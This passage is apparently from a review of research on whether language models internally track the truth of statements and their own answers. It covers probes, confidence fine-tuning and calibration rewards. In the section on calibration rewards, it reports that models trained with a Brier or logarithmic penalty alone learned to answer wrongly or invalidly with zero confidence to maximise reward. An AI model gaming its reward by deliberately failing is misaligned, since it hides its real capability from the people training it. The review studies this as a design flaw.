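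Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model uses the direction. They gave LLaMA-2-13B a prompt that asked it to label statements TRUE or FALSE, and added the probe's direction to the hidden states of a false statement about a Spanish word. They scored the effect from 0, for no change, to 1, for labelling false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones. The direction trained on city statements and their negations scored 0.85. A direction trained on likely text scored 0.70 in the same test, which makes the first result less conclusive. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why the likely-text direction was so effective, though the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability on these statements may be part of the reason. They also note that simple, uncontroversial statements cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed".

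Azaria and Mitchell suggested a reason for a model to represent truth. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to go on to correct the misconception, so recognising the falsehood helps predict the next words. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, reproduced a version of this in a one-layer toy model. In their training data, true statements appeared near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved its predictions. This mechanism could explain why a model would track whether the text it reads is true, but it doesn't obviously explain why it would track whether its own next answer will be wrong.

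### Two directions instead of one

Marks and Tegmark showed that training on negations helps, but not whether there is one truth direction or a separate one for each type of statement. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, proposed that two directions account for most of the pattern. They approximate the hidden state of a statement as

$$\hat{a} = \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

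Here $\mu$ is the average hidden state for the dataset, $\tau$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general direction $t_G$ points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ points from false to true for affirmative statements but from true to false for negated ones.

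A probe that learns from the averages of affirmative statements finds the sum, $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the score of a true statement minus the score of a false one is then

$$2\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = 2\,\bigl(\|t_G\|^2 - \|t_P\|^2\bigr)$$

So whether the probe transfers depends on which of the two directions is longer. In a two-dimensional example that ignores $\mu$, $t_G$ is one unit long on the horizontal axis and $t_P$ lies on the vertical axis. If $t_P$ is also one unit long, true affirmative statements are at (1, 1), false affirmative ones at (−1, −1), true negated ones at (1, −1) and false negated ones at (−1, 1). The table gives the scores of a probe trained on affirmative statements for three lengths of $t_P$.

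| Statement | Length 0.5 | Length 1 | Length 2 | Probe trained on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | 1.25 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| False, affirmative | −1.25 | −2 | −5 | −1 |
| True, negated | 0.75 | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| False, negated | −0.75 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The affirmative-trained probe separates affirmative statements perfectly at all three lengths of $t_P$. On negated statements, it works when $t_P$ is shorter than $t_G$, drops to chance when they are equally long, and swaps true and false when $t_P$ is longer, much as Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$, so the last column is the same for all three lengths.

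Bürger and colleagues found that the general direction $t_G$ in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B separated true from false statements, both affirmative and negated, with an AUROC of 0.98. Their classifier, which combines $t_G$ with a correction for polarity, was 93.9% accurate on held-out topics. Plain logistic regression trained on the same mixture reached 94.6%, so the improvement on new topics came from the training data rather than the method. The general direction also worked on German translations and on statements joined by "and" or "or".

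They also found signals that did not transfer. After removing both directions from the hidden states, they could still train a probe to separate true from false statements about cities, but it failed on other topics. A probe trained on a single topic may therefore learn a general signal, a topic-specific one or a mixture, and a developer can't tell which from its score on that topic.

Bürger and colleagues also tested their classifier on lies. In one role-play, an estate agent has to sell a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about pests. The classifier was 94% accurate on 104 clear-cut replies, compared with 79% for logistic regression. The role-play is very different from the training statements, but the prompt mentioned the termites, so the model had the truth available when it wrote the falsehood. That is often not the case when a model gets a trivia question wrong.

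### Whether the model or the layer decides

Two later studies disagree about why probes fail on negated statements. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, attribute the failure to the model. They trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated statements about the same topic. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four with each of Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, five with Llama-3.1-70B, and all six with the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-70B. Among the more capable models, the type of probe made little difference. Bao and colleagues concluded that stronger models represent truth more consistently and that Levinstein and Herrmann had mistaken a weakness of the model for a weakness of the probes.

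Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that transfer from affirmative to negated statements depends on the layer. They trained a separate probe at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative city statements ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, probes trained the same way transferred well. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction $t_P$ accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general direction $t_G$ for about 9%. At layer 12, the layer Bürger and colleagues had studied in LLaMA3-8B, each accounted for about 33%, and $t_G$ dominated after that. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the two-direction picture describes a transition between layers rather than a universal property of language models.

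Bao and colleagues used one layer per model, and for Llama-3.1-8B it was layer 12, where the two directions are about equally strong. The equation predicts transfer close to chance at that layer, so small differences between topics could move the AUROC above or below 0.5. Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, so four successes out of six is roughly what one might expect. A later layer might have given a different count.

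But layer can't be the whole explanation. LLaMA 30b has 60 layers, and Levinstein and Herrmann's probes failed on negated facts at all three they tried (52, 56 and the last). Marks and Tegmark had also seen results vary with both model size and layer. "Larger than" and "smaller than" statements separated in opposite directions in the 13B model but in a common direction in the 70B model, while city statements and their negations aligned in the later layers of the 13B model. It seems most likely that the balance between the two directions shifts with depth, and that weaker models complete the shift later or not at all.

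### From recalling facts to working things out

The two studies also differ on how far truth probes transfer beyond simple statements, mostly because they tested different things. Bao and colleagues report good generalisation to question answering, while Poulis and colleagues find sharp limits.

| | Bao and colleagues | Poulis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama-3.1-8B for question answering | Llama 3B and 8B, Gemma 2B and 9B, all instruction-tuned |
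| Layers | One, chosen by how well it separates true from false | All |
| Training data | Affirmative and negated statements on six topics | One task at a time |
| Test data | Exam, trivia and reading questions, summaries | City statements and arithmetic of rising difficulty |
| Standard for success | AUROC above 0.5 | AUROC, compared across tasks and layers |

Poulis and colleagues kept the facts simple and increased the number of steps needed to check them. One of their harder statements is "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities scored about 1.0 on such lists but only about 0.6 on lists of five. Accuracy already fell with three cities, probably because the model can check two cities without counting. Similarly, a probe trained on two-step sums scored about 0.65 on three-step sums. They think difficulty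 limits transfer, whereas under the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis of the same year, the limit depends on the kind of truth involved, such as empirical or fictional.

Poor transfer only partly explains these failures. Even a probe trained directly on five-city lists reached only about 0.75, so there was little signal to find. If the model hasn't computed the count by the end of the sentence, its hidden states can't show whether the sentence is true. Poulis and colleagues left the link with the models' own performance to future work, so it is unclear how often the models could judge these statements at all.

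Transfer also depended on the wording of the prompt. Probes trained on arithmetic transferred poorly to statements about cities when the model read the statements alone. When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?", they transferred almost perfectly to simple city statements, including negated ones, but still not to counting. Probes trained without that question often did worse on hidden states produced with it, so a developer who changes the prompt may have to retrain the probe.

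Bao's questions mostly test recall, so they fall on the easier side of this boundary. On MMLU, Bao and colleagues paired each question with one right and one wrong answer and tested whether the probe could tell them apart. Few-shot examples in the prompt generally helped, even when some were wrong, which fits with the effect of instructions. Probes trained on plain statements ranked MMLU answers better than probes trained on MMLU. This may be because the MMLU probes overfitted, which could easily happen with about 4,000 training examples for hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The summarisation test is weaker evidence because the true and false summaries came from different datasets, and the probe may have distinguished the datasets rather than true from false summaries.

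### Applying a truth probe to the model's own answers

In nearly all of these tests, researchers supplied the statement or answer, but in Bao's TriviaQA test, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 20 answers to each question. A probe trained only on plain statements then accepted or rejected each answer. Overall, 55% of the answers were right. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were right, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were right. If all the rejected answers had been wrong, 69% of the accepted ones would have been right.

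So a direction learned from sentences about cities and chemical elements carries some information about whether the model's trivia answers are correct. But Bao and colleagues did not compare the probe with token probability, which should do well on this test. Random sampling produces some answers to which the model assigns low probability, and a score based on output probabilities would give many of those low scores without any training. Sequence probability also worked well on short answers in Stacey's tests of Llama 3.1 8B. The TriviaQA result therefore doesn't show that the truth direction adds any information beyond the output probabilities.

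## Fine-tuning models to report confidence, from 2024

Fine-tuning changes a model's hidden states, so the model could learn to compute information about its answers that it didn't compute before. It could also learn the quirks of its training datasets more thoroughly than a small probe would. Kapoor and colleagues tested which effect matters more by training a probe and a fine-tuned model on the same graded answers.

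### Three ways to learn from graded answers

The roughly 20,000 training examples came from 16 datasets of science, mathematics, reading and common-sense questions, and the MMLU exam was held out for testing. Six models supplied the answers: LLaMA-2 7B, LLaMA-2 13B, Mistral 7B and the chat version of each. A multiple-choice answer counted as right if its letter matched the key. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the answers that models wrote out in full. On five MMLU subjects, accuracy as graded by GPT-3.5 Turbo differed from accuracy as graded by humans by 8.7 points on average, about half the gap for simple string matching.

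Each estimator learned to predict the grade from the question and the proposed answer. The three variants differ in how much of the model they can change.

| Variant | What training changes | Source of the confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | A small neural network | The network, reading the frozen model's last layer |
| LoRA | The same network, plus adapters inside the model | The network, reading the adapted model's last layer |
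| LoRA + Prompt | Adapters inside the model | The probability of "ii" (yes) when asked if the answer is correct |

Training on grades alone can pull a model a long way from its original behaviour. To limit this, Kapoor's team added a penalty to the loss for both adapter variants. It compares the probabilities that the original model, $p$, and the fine-tuned model, $q$, assign to the tokens of the answer:

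$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, so the penalty is zero when the two models agree exactly. Nearly all of the gain from training with this penalty was in calibration. Averaged over six models, ECE fell from 29.9% to 10.8%, while AUROC rose only from 0.702 to 0.716.

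On multiple-choice MMLU, the probe alone beat the untrained baselines. On open-ended MMLU, where models had to write their answers, good results required both the adapters and the prompt. Training on 1,000 graded examples worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

### New subjects, formats and code

The training set contained almost no social science, yet the LoRA + Prompt estimator did about as well on MMLU's social science questions as on the other subjects. This is a mild shift from the training data, since the questions still look like exam questions.

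Kapoor and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which the answer format changed. They trained estimators on multiple-choice answers and applied them to open-ended ones, then did the reverse. Transfer from multiple choice to open-ended was more difficult, and the probe did not generalise well in that direction. LoRA + Prompt did generalise, and it even outperformed a probe trained on open-ended answers. This is the clearest evidence from their work that changing the model's weights helps with transfer.

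However, the comparison used one probe, which read only the last layer. The choice of layer mattered a lot for truth probes, so a probe on a middle layer might have closed some of the gap.

The largest shift was to programming problems, which were absent from the training data. The baseline was the unmodified model's probability that its answer was true.

| Model | Programs that were correct | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, LoRA + Prompt | ECE, untrained | ECE, LoRA + Prompt |
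|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | 3.2% | 0.569 | 0.800 | 41.0% | 46.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.4% | 0.662 | 0.851 | 70.2% | 21.4% |

Discrimination improved a lot for both models, but calibration improved only for Mistral. LLaMA-2 got almost everything wrong, so an average confidence of about 50% would produce its ECE of 46%. The estimator was trained on datasets with a much larger share of correct answers, and its scores didn't fall nearly enough on this task. LLaMA-2's AUROC depends on very few correct programs.

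### What the adapters learned

An estimator could do well on these tests by learning which kinds of question a model tends to get wrong. To measure how well this alone would work, Kapoor and colleagues kept the questions and grades but replaced every answer in the training set with an incorrect option. The grades then had no connection to the answers, so the estimator could only learn from the questions.

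It did about as well as the probe, but much worse than an estimator trained on the real answers. Classifiers using general-purpose sentence embeddings also matched the probe on open-ended MMLU. So the probe did no better than a classifier could from the text alone, while the fine-tuned estimator had learned something about whether an answer fits its question.

A model can also learn to judge answers it did not write. When Kapoor's team trained Mistral 7B to judge LLaMA-2 7B's answers, Mistral ranked them better than LLaMA-2 did after the same training. Mistral is the more capable model, and a capable model can often tell that an answer is wrong even if another model wrote it. LLaMA-2 may still have had some private information about its own answers, but if so, that information helped less than Mistral's extra knowledge.

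This is convenient for developers, who could train one good open model to judge a closed model's answers, given a set of graded examples. It is less encouraging as evidence that models know about themselves, because fine-tuning seems to have produced a better grader, which can transfer well without any general signal of self-knowledge.

### Confidence in words, across subjects

Kapoor's best estimator relies on a token probability, which most users never see. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B to write a confidence score between 0 and 1 next to each answer.

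To set a target for each question, they sampled ten answers and calculated the share that matched the most common one. They then replaced this consistency score with the model's actual accuracy on questions with the same score. For example, eight of the ten answers to a question from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, might agree. If the most common answer was right on only 35% of questions with that score, the target would be about 0.35. They also added a little random noise to each target to discourage the model from repeating a few round numbers. Unlike Lin's targets, these targets can distinguish an easy question from a hard one of the same type.

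The training data came from MMLU-Pro, GSM8K and TriviaQA. A version of GPT-4.1-mini trained on all three improved greatly on new questions from those datasets. On GSM8K, its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.06. The scores before training were unusually bad, partly because Steyvers and colleagues had removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed. Removing them lowered the model's accuracy on the GSM8K questions from 46% to 23%, and lower accuracy makes an overconfident model look worse.

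Consistency across ten answers sampled from the model without fine-tuning gives much of the same information as the fine-tuned model's confidence. Used as a confidence score, consistency had an AUROC of 0.71 on MMLU-Pro, 0.80 on GSM8K and 0.79 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.67, 0.77 and 0.86 for the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model therefore ranked answers better only on TriviaQA, but it needs one answer instead of ten.

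The gains on other subjects were much smaller. Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medical cases (MetaMedQA) and legal reasoning (LegalBench). Average AUROC rose by 0.05 and average ECE fell by 0.03. Both measures improved on medicine and law, but on TruthfulQA AUROC improved while ECE worsened from 0.10 to 0.18.

The likely reason is that the original model almost always gave a confidence of 0.85 to 0.95. It was probably right on most TruthfulQA questions, given the low ECE and only two options per question, so those confidences looked well calibrated there. Training on questions chosen to be difficult taught the model to give lower numbers, and it kept doing so on an easier dataset.

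Another experiment helps explain why ranking transferred more consistently than calibration. When Steyvers's team trained the model on raw consistency scores, without converting them to accuracy, AUROC on the training datasets hardly changed but ECE was 0.27 higher. Agreement among the samples was enough to rank answers, but calibration also depended on how often agreement meant a correct answer. That rate differs between datasets, so a model can't learn it for a new dataset without graded answers from that dataset.

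### Rating one answer and comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also changed the form of the confidence judgement but kept the subjects the same. In the comparison task, the model is given two questions and picks the one it is more likely to answer correctly. If rating and comparing rely on the same internal signal, training on one should help with the other.

The table gives GPT-4.1-mini's results on the rating task after each kind of training. Each cell shows AUROC, then ECE.

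| Unseen dataset | Before training | Trained to rate | Trained to compare | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.67, 0.10 | 0.73, 0.18 | 0.63, 0.13 | 0.76, 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.75, 0.18 | 0.69, 0.27 | 0.79, 0.15 |
| LegalBench | 0.58, 0.33 | 0.63, 0.20 | 0.58, 0.27 | 0.66, 0.15 |

Training a model to choose between two questions did not improve either the calibration or the ranking of its confidence ratings. Poor calibration is unsurprising, because the comparison task gives the model no practice with numbers. It is more interesting that the ratings also failed to rank questions well, since the task teaches ranking.

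Transfer from rating to comparing was also poor, though the result depends on the measure. The share of pairs in which the model picked the question with the higher consistency score fell slightly. Among pairs where the model got exactly one question right, the share in which it picked that question rose from 0.66 to 0.74 on MetaMedQA and from 0.70 to 0.74 on LegalBench, but fell from 0.47 to 0.44 on TruthfulQA. Steyvers and colleagues report no average change.

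Training on both rating and comparison gave the best ratings, with higher AUROC and better calibration than training on rating alone. The gains were similar in size for GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. For comparisons on the three unseen datasets, adding rating training to comparison training raised agreement with the consistency scores from 0.67 to 0.73 for GPT-4.1-mini but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.66 for Llama. If the joint training set was the two sets combined, it was more than twice as large as the rating set, so some of the benefit may come from having more examples.

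The variety of subjects in the training data also affected transfer. GPT-4.1-mini models trained to compare questions from only one dataset showed little or no improvement on the other two, and a model trained on TriviaQA got worse on GSM8K.

### A missing signal or a poor report

Steyvers and colleagues interpret the failed transfer as a sign that rating and comparing are separate routines rather than two uses of one uncertainty signal. That doesn't follow, because a model could have a single signal and still need separate practice at turning it into a number and into a choice. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether joint training improves the signal itself or the model's ability to report it.

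*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) favours the reporting explanation. It describes one direction in a model's hidden states that carries well-calibrated information about accuracy, and another that controls the model's stated confidence. The cosine similarity between them was below 0.04, about what two random directions would have in a space with thousands of dimensions, so the stated confidence seems to make almost no use of the accuracy information. Adding the second direction to the hidden states changed the stated confidence across datasets. This way of controlling the report therefore transfers, but it doesn't make the report accurate on a new task.

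Measurements inside fine-tuned models support the same conclusion. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) found that training made the model report much lower confidence in wrong answers without reducing accuracy. The hidden states at the confidence token also became more clearly ordered from low to high confidence, and the late layers separated the confidence levels more sharply. Changes in the late layers would be expected if the model had already computed the relevant information and training mainly connected it to the output.

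If fine-tuning only improves how a model reports its confidence, a good probe on the original model should transfer as well as the fine-tuned model does. Kapoor's results seem to contradict this, but they are inconclusive because the probe used only the last layer.

### A reward for truthful confidence

Kapoor's and Steyvers's methods train models on answers collected beforehand. In reinforcement learning, a model instead generates answers during training and receives a numerical reward for each. Developers commonly use this to train reasoning models, which write out their working before answering. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess receives the same reward as a well-founded answer, so this reward does not train the model to report doubt.

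Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty. The model writes an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a right answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

The method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The table shows the model's expected reward for different levels of stated confidence when its answer has a 60% chance of being right.

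| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2-(q-p)^2$, which is highest when the model states the true probability, $q=p$. That maximum is $p^2$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. An answer with a 30% chance of being right has an expected reward of at most 0.09.

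Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, an honest 60% answer has an expected reward of −0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it became perfectly calibrated, but its accuracy fell to zero.

A logarithmic penalty can cause the same problem even when the model also earns a point for being right. An honest 60% answer would then earn about −0.07 on average, again worse than a deliberate mistake. In a toy game where the model guessed the next of five outcomes, the logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence almost every time. This did not happen on real questions, and the logarithmic version's results on unseen datasets were nearly the same as RLCR's.

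The proof concerns a model that fully maximises its reward on the questions it trains on. It gives no guarantee for other questions.

### Results on unseen datasets

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of supporting text. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model had to learn when its evidence was incomplete. They tested it on ordinary HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

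The paper compares RLCR with several confidence estimators for a model trained only to be correct. One was a linear probe on the model's last layer. Another was a separate 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to predict whether an answer was right. A third came from training the original model further with the Brier penalty, applied only to the part of the output that discusses and states confidence.

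| Source of the confidence score | HotpotQA AUROC | HotpotQA ECE | Unseen datasets, AUROC | Unseen datasets, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, trained on correctness only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Separate fine-tuned classifier | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Confidence training added afterwards | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
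| RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR had the best average discrimination and calibration on unseen datasets. Its discrimination was nearly the same on those datasets as on HotpotQA, but its expected calibration error (ECE) was seven times as high.

Unlike the other two methods, RLCR trained the model to answer and to judge its answers at the same time. Confidence training added afterwards also changed the model's weights, but it transferred no better than the separate classifier, so changing the weights is not enough to explain RLCR's success. Damani and colleagues suggest that the two goals may reinforce each other, or that a model already trained only for correctness is a poor starting point.

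Having the model write about its uncertainty also improved calibration, but less than the reward did. Without the written analysis, RLCR's ECE on unseen datasets rose from 0.21 to 0.26. Asking the correctness-trained model for the same kind of analysis reduced its ECE only from 0.46 to 0.39.

The comparison with the probe and classifier is weakened because they scored the correctness-trained model's answers, whereas RLCR scored its own, which were right more often on several datasets. Some of the difference in AUROC could come from how easy the answers were to judge. When the same team repeated the experiment with OLMo-2 7B and Qwen3-8B, RLCR again had better ranking and calibration than correctness-only training on unseen datasets, with AUROCs of 0.65 and 0.71. These repetitions did not include the probe or the classifier.

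### Where the averages mislead

The six unseen datasets differ greatly in difficulty. The next table lists them from hardest to easiest for the RLCR model.

| Unseen dataset | Accuracy | AUROC, RLCR | AUROC, token probability | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 42% | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 45% | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.19 |
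| TriviaQA | 61% | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 86% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91% | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Calibration was best on TriviaQA, where accuracy was close to the model's 62% on HotpotQA, and worst on SimpleQA and CommonsenseQA, where accuracy was lowest and highest. If the calibration errors on each of those two datasets mostly go in one direction, average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA, a gap of only about 15 points when accuracy differed by 79. The model seems to have learned roughly how often it is right on HotpotQA and adjusted its confidence too little on other datasets.

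A model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.09 on CommonsenseQA, far better than RLCR's 0.30. Damani and colleagues explain that this model reports near-certainty in all its answers, which happens to suit a dataset where it is right 91% of the time. The same coincidence probably made the untrained GPT-4.1-mini look well calibrated on TruthfulQA.

Discrimination was also uneven across datasets. On GPQA, RLCR was barely above chance. On the two mathematics datasets, the untrained token probabilities had a higher AUROC than RLCR, although again for a different model's answers. RLCR's advantage over that baseline came entirely from the other four datasets.

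The choice of training data also affected transfer. Training with RLCR on mathematics instead of HotpotQA lowered AUROC from 0.73 to 0.67 on TriviaQA, from 0.73 to 0.62 on CommonsenseQA and from 0.60 to 0.52 on SimpleQA, but raised it slightly on GPQA, from 0.55 to 0.57. HotpotQA with missing evidence may be better training data for factual questions than mathematics is.

In a variation on the mathematics experiment, Damani's team first fine-tuned the model on 500 worked examples with written discussions of possible errors, and then applied RLCR. Average AUROC on unseen datasets rose from 0.60 to 0.66, but accuracy fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer in its working and then wrote an unrelated number in the answer field. After the team added a one-line warning to the prompt, accuracy recovered to 49.8% and AUROC fell to 0.62. Some of the gain in AUROC had probably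 come from detecting the model's own absurd answers, such as a number in reply to a question about a person.

### Further tests in 2026

Later studies have repeated the calibration gains more often than they have tested new tasks. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B on DeepScaler, a mathematics dataset, and found better calibration in both without reducing accuracy. Such training therefore works on more than one family of models, but this result doesn't show that a model trained on mathematics can judge its answers to other kinds of questions.

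*CALIBER* (2026) is a closer test of cross-task transfer. Its models state their confidence once before reasoning and again afterwards. They were trained on BigMathDigits, which is what Damani's team had called its mathematics set, and tested on GPQA, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. At both 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, *CALIBER* was better calibrated on GPQA and TriviaQA, with a lower ECE than the best trained method that states confidence only once. The paper treats SimpleQA separately as a more extreme shift. Damani's mathematics-trained model had also done poorly on SimpleQA, with an ECE of 0.54 compared with 0.10 on TriviaQA.

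*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trains models to express the uncertainty they actually have, rather than to predict whether their answers are correct. A model that gives the same wrong answer every time would be faithful if it sounded certain, so faithfulness on new datasets would not mean that a model's confidence predicts correctness there.

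Reinforcement learning may also be limited by the confidence values that a model already produces, according to *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026). A model that never reports a confidence of 0.3 can't be rewarded for doing so, and before training GPT-4.1-mini mostly reported 0.85, 0.90 or 0.95. The paper proposes supervised training on a wider range of confidence values before reinforcement learning. Damani's 500 worked examples taught the model to discuss possible errors but contained no confidence scores, so they did not provide this training.

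## Probes trained on one dataset and tested on others, from 2024

Kapoor's team pooled many datasets to train their probe. Other researchers trained a separate probe on each dataset and tested it on all the others. This can show which kinds of task share a signal. CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023). They used three tasks in which Llama 2 13B had to base its answer on information in the prompt: summarising news articles, replying in conversations using a supplied fact, and describing restaurants from a list of attributes.

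An answer counted as a hallucination if any part of it lacked support in the supplied information, even if that part was true. For example, if an article mentions a Nubian goat but doesn't give the breed's origin, a summary that adds that the breed is British contains a hallucination. Three people annotated each answer. Each layer's probe took a weighted average of the hidden states across the answer, and a final step combined the probes from all the layers.

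CH-Wang's team measured success with F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that contained a hallucination) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the probe flagged). F1 has no fixed chance level. Flagging every answer gives an F1 of $2p/(1+p)$, where $p$ is the share of answers that contain hallucinations, and this is high when hallucinations are common. Hallucinations occurred in 28% of the summaries, 54% of the restaurant descriptions and 70% of the conversational replies.

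| Test task | Flag every answer | Token probability | Probe from one other task | Probe from both other tasks | Probe from the same task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.67 (replies), 0.65 (restaurants) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Replies | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.84 (summaries), 0.81 (restaurants) | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Restaurants | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.06 (summaries), 0.71 (replies) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

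On the reply and restaurant tasks, the transferred probes did little or no better than flagging everything. On summaries, they did almost as well as the probe trained on summaries, but only slightly better than token probability. CH-Wang and colleagues describe the overall result as a lack of generalisation, which fits the first two tasks better than the third.

The F1 score of 0.06 may be mostly a problem with the cut-off. An F1 that low means the probe missed more than 90% of the hallucinated descriptions. It had learned from summaries, where hallucinations were about half as common, and may have scored nearly every restaurant description below the cut-off for flagging a hallucination. It could still have ranked the descriptions well, which F1 doesn't measure.

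CH-Wang and colleagues give two possible reasons for the poor transfer. Each probe may have learned quirks of its own dataset, in which case training on many tasks might help. Or there may be no consistent hallucination signal to find. Training on two tasks hardly improved on training on the better one alone, but two tasks are too few to decide between these explanations.

The same team also kept the task fixed and changed where the errors came from. For summaries, they used a dataset in which people had edited correct summaries to make them wrong. For replies and restaurant descriptions, they altered the supplied information so that a correct human-written answer no longer matched it. When tested on the model's own errors, probes trained on these planted errors had an F1 of 0.66 for summaries, 0.83 for replies and 0.71 for restaurant descriptions, compared with 0.75, 0.94 and 0.90 for probes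 trained on the model's own errors. So a probe can transfer poorly even when the subject and format stay the same. Truth probes may have the same problem, because they also learn from falsehoods that researchers have written.

### Ten datasets in every pairing

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, tested many more pairs, using ten datasets and four models (the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B). The models could answer at any length. The researchers usually graded an answer as correct if the right answer appeared in it before any wrong alternative. They checked this rule by hand and used a judge model for the one dataset where the rule often failed. They left out questions the model refused to answer.

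The probes used logistic regression on the hidden state at the "exact answer", the few tokens that determine whether a response is right, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". A language model located these tokens when simple rules could not. With the instruction-tuned Mistral, probing at the exact answer instead of the last token of the response raised AUROC from 0.71 to 0.85 on TriviaQA and from 0.74 to 0.92 on a set of mathematics problems.

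For the transfer test, Orgad and colleagues found the layer and token that worked best on the target dataset. They then trained a probe at that position on each of the other datasets and applied it to the target. A developer would need graded answers from the new task to copy this procedure. The procedure also may not give the best possible transfer, because the best position for a probe trained on the target may be a poor one for a probe trained on another dataset.

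Most of the pairs beat chance, but few had a higher AUROC than the untrained baseline Orgad's team used, which was the lowest logit among the exact-answer tokens. A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting its scores into probabilities. The pairs that did beat the baseline were mostly datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, all of which test factual recall, and among three datasets that test common-sense reasoning.

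Orgad and colleagues concluded that language models have several "skill-specific" ways of representing truthfulness instead of a universal one. That conclusion depends on how much a transferred probe could have improved on the baseline, how the team scored reversed signals, and whether a probe that performs as well as the baseline only picks up the same signal.

### How much room the baseline leaves

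The next table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned Mistral. The "best untrained" column shows the highest score on each dataset among 14 untrained methods. These include other ways of combining token probabilities, as well as asking the model whether its answer is true. Choosing the best method after seeing the scores slightly overstates how well these methods perform.

| Dataset | What the model must do | Lowest logit | Best untrained | Probe trained on the same dataset |
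|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Recall facts | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| HotpotQA | Recall and combine facts | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Movies | Name the actor who played a role | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
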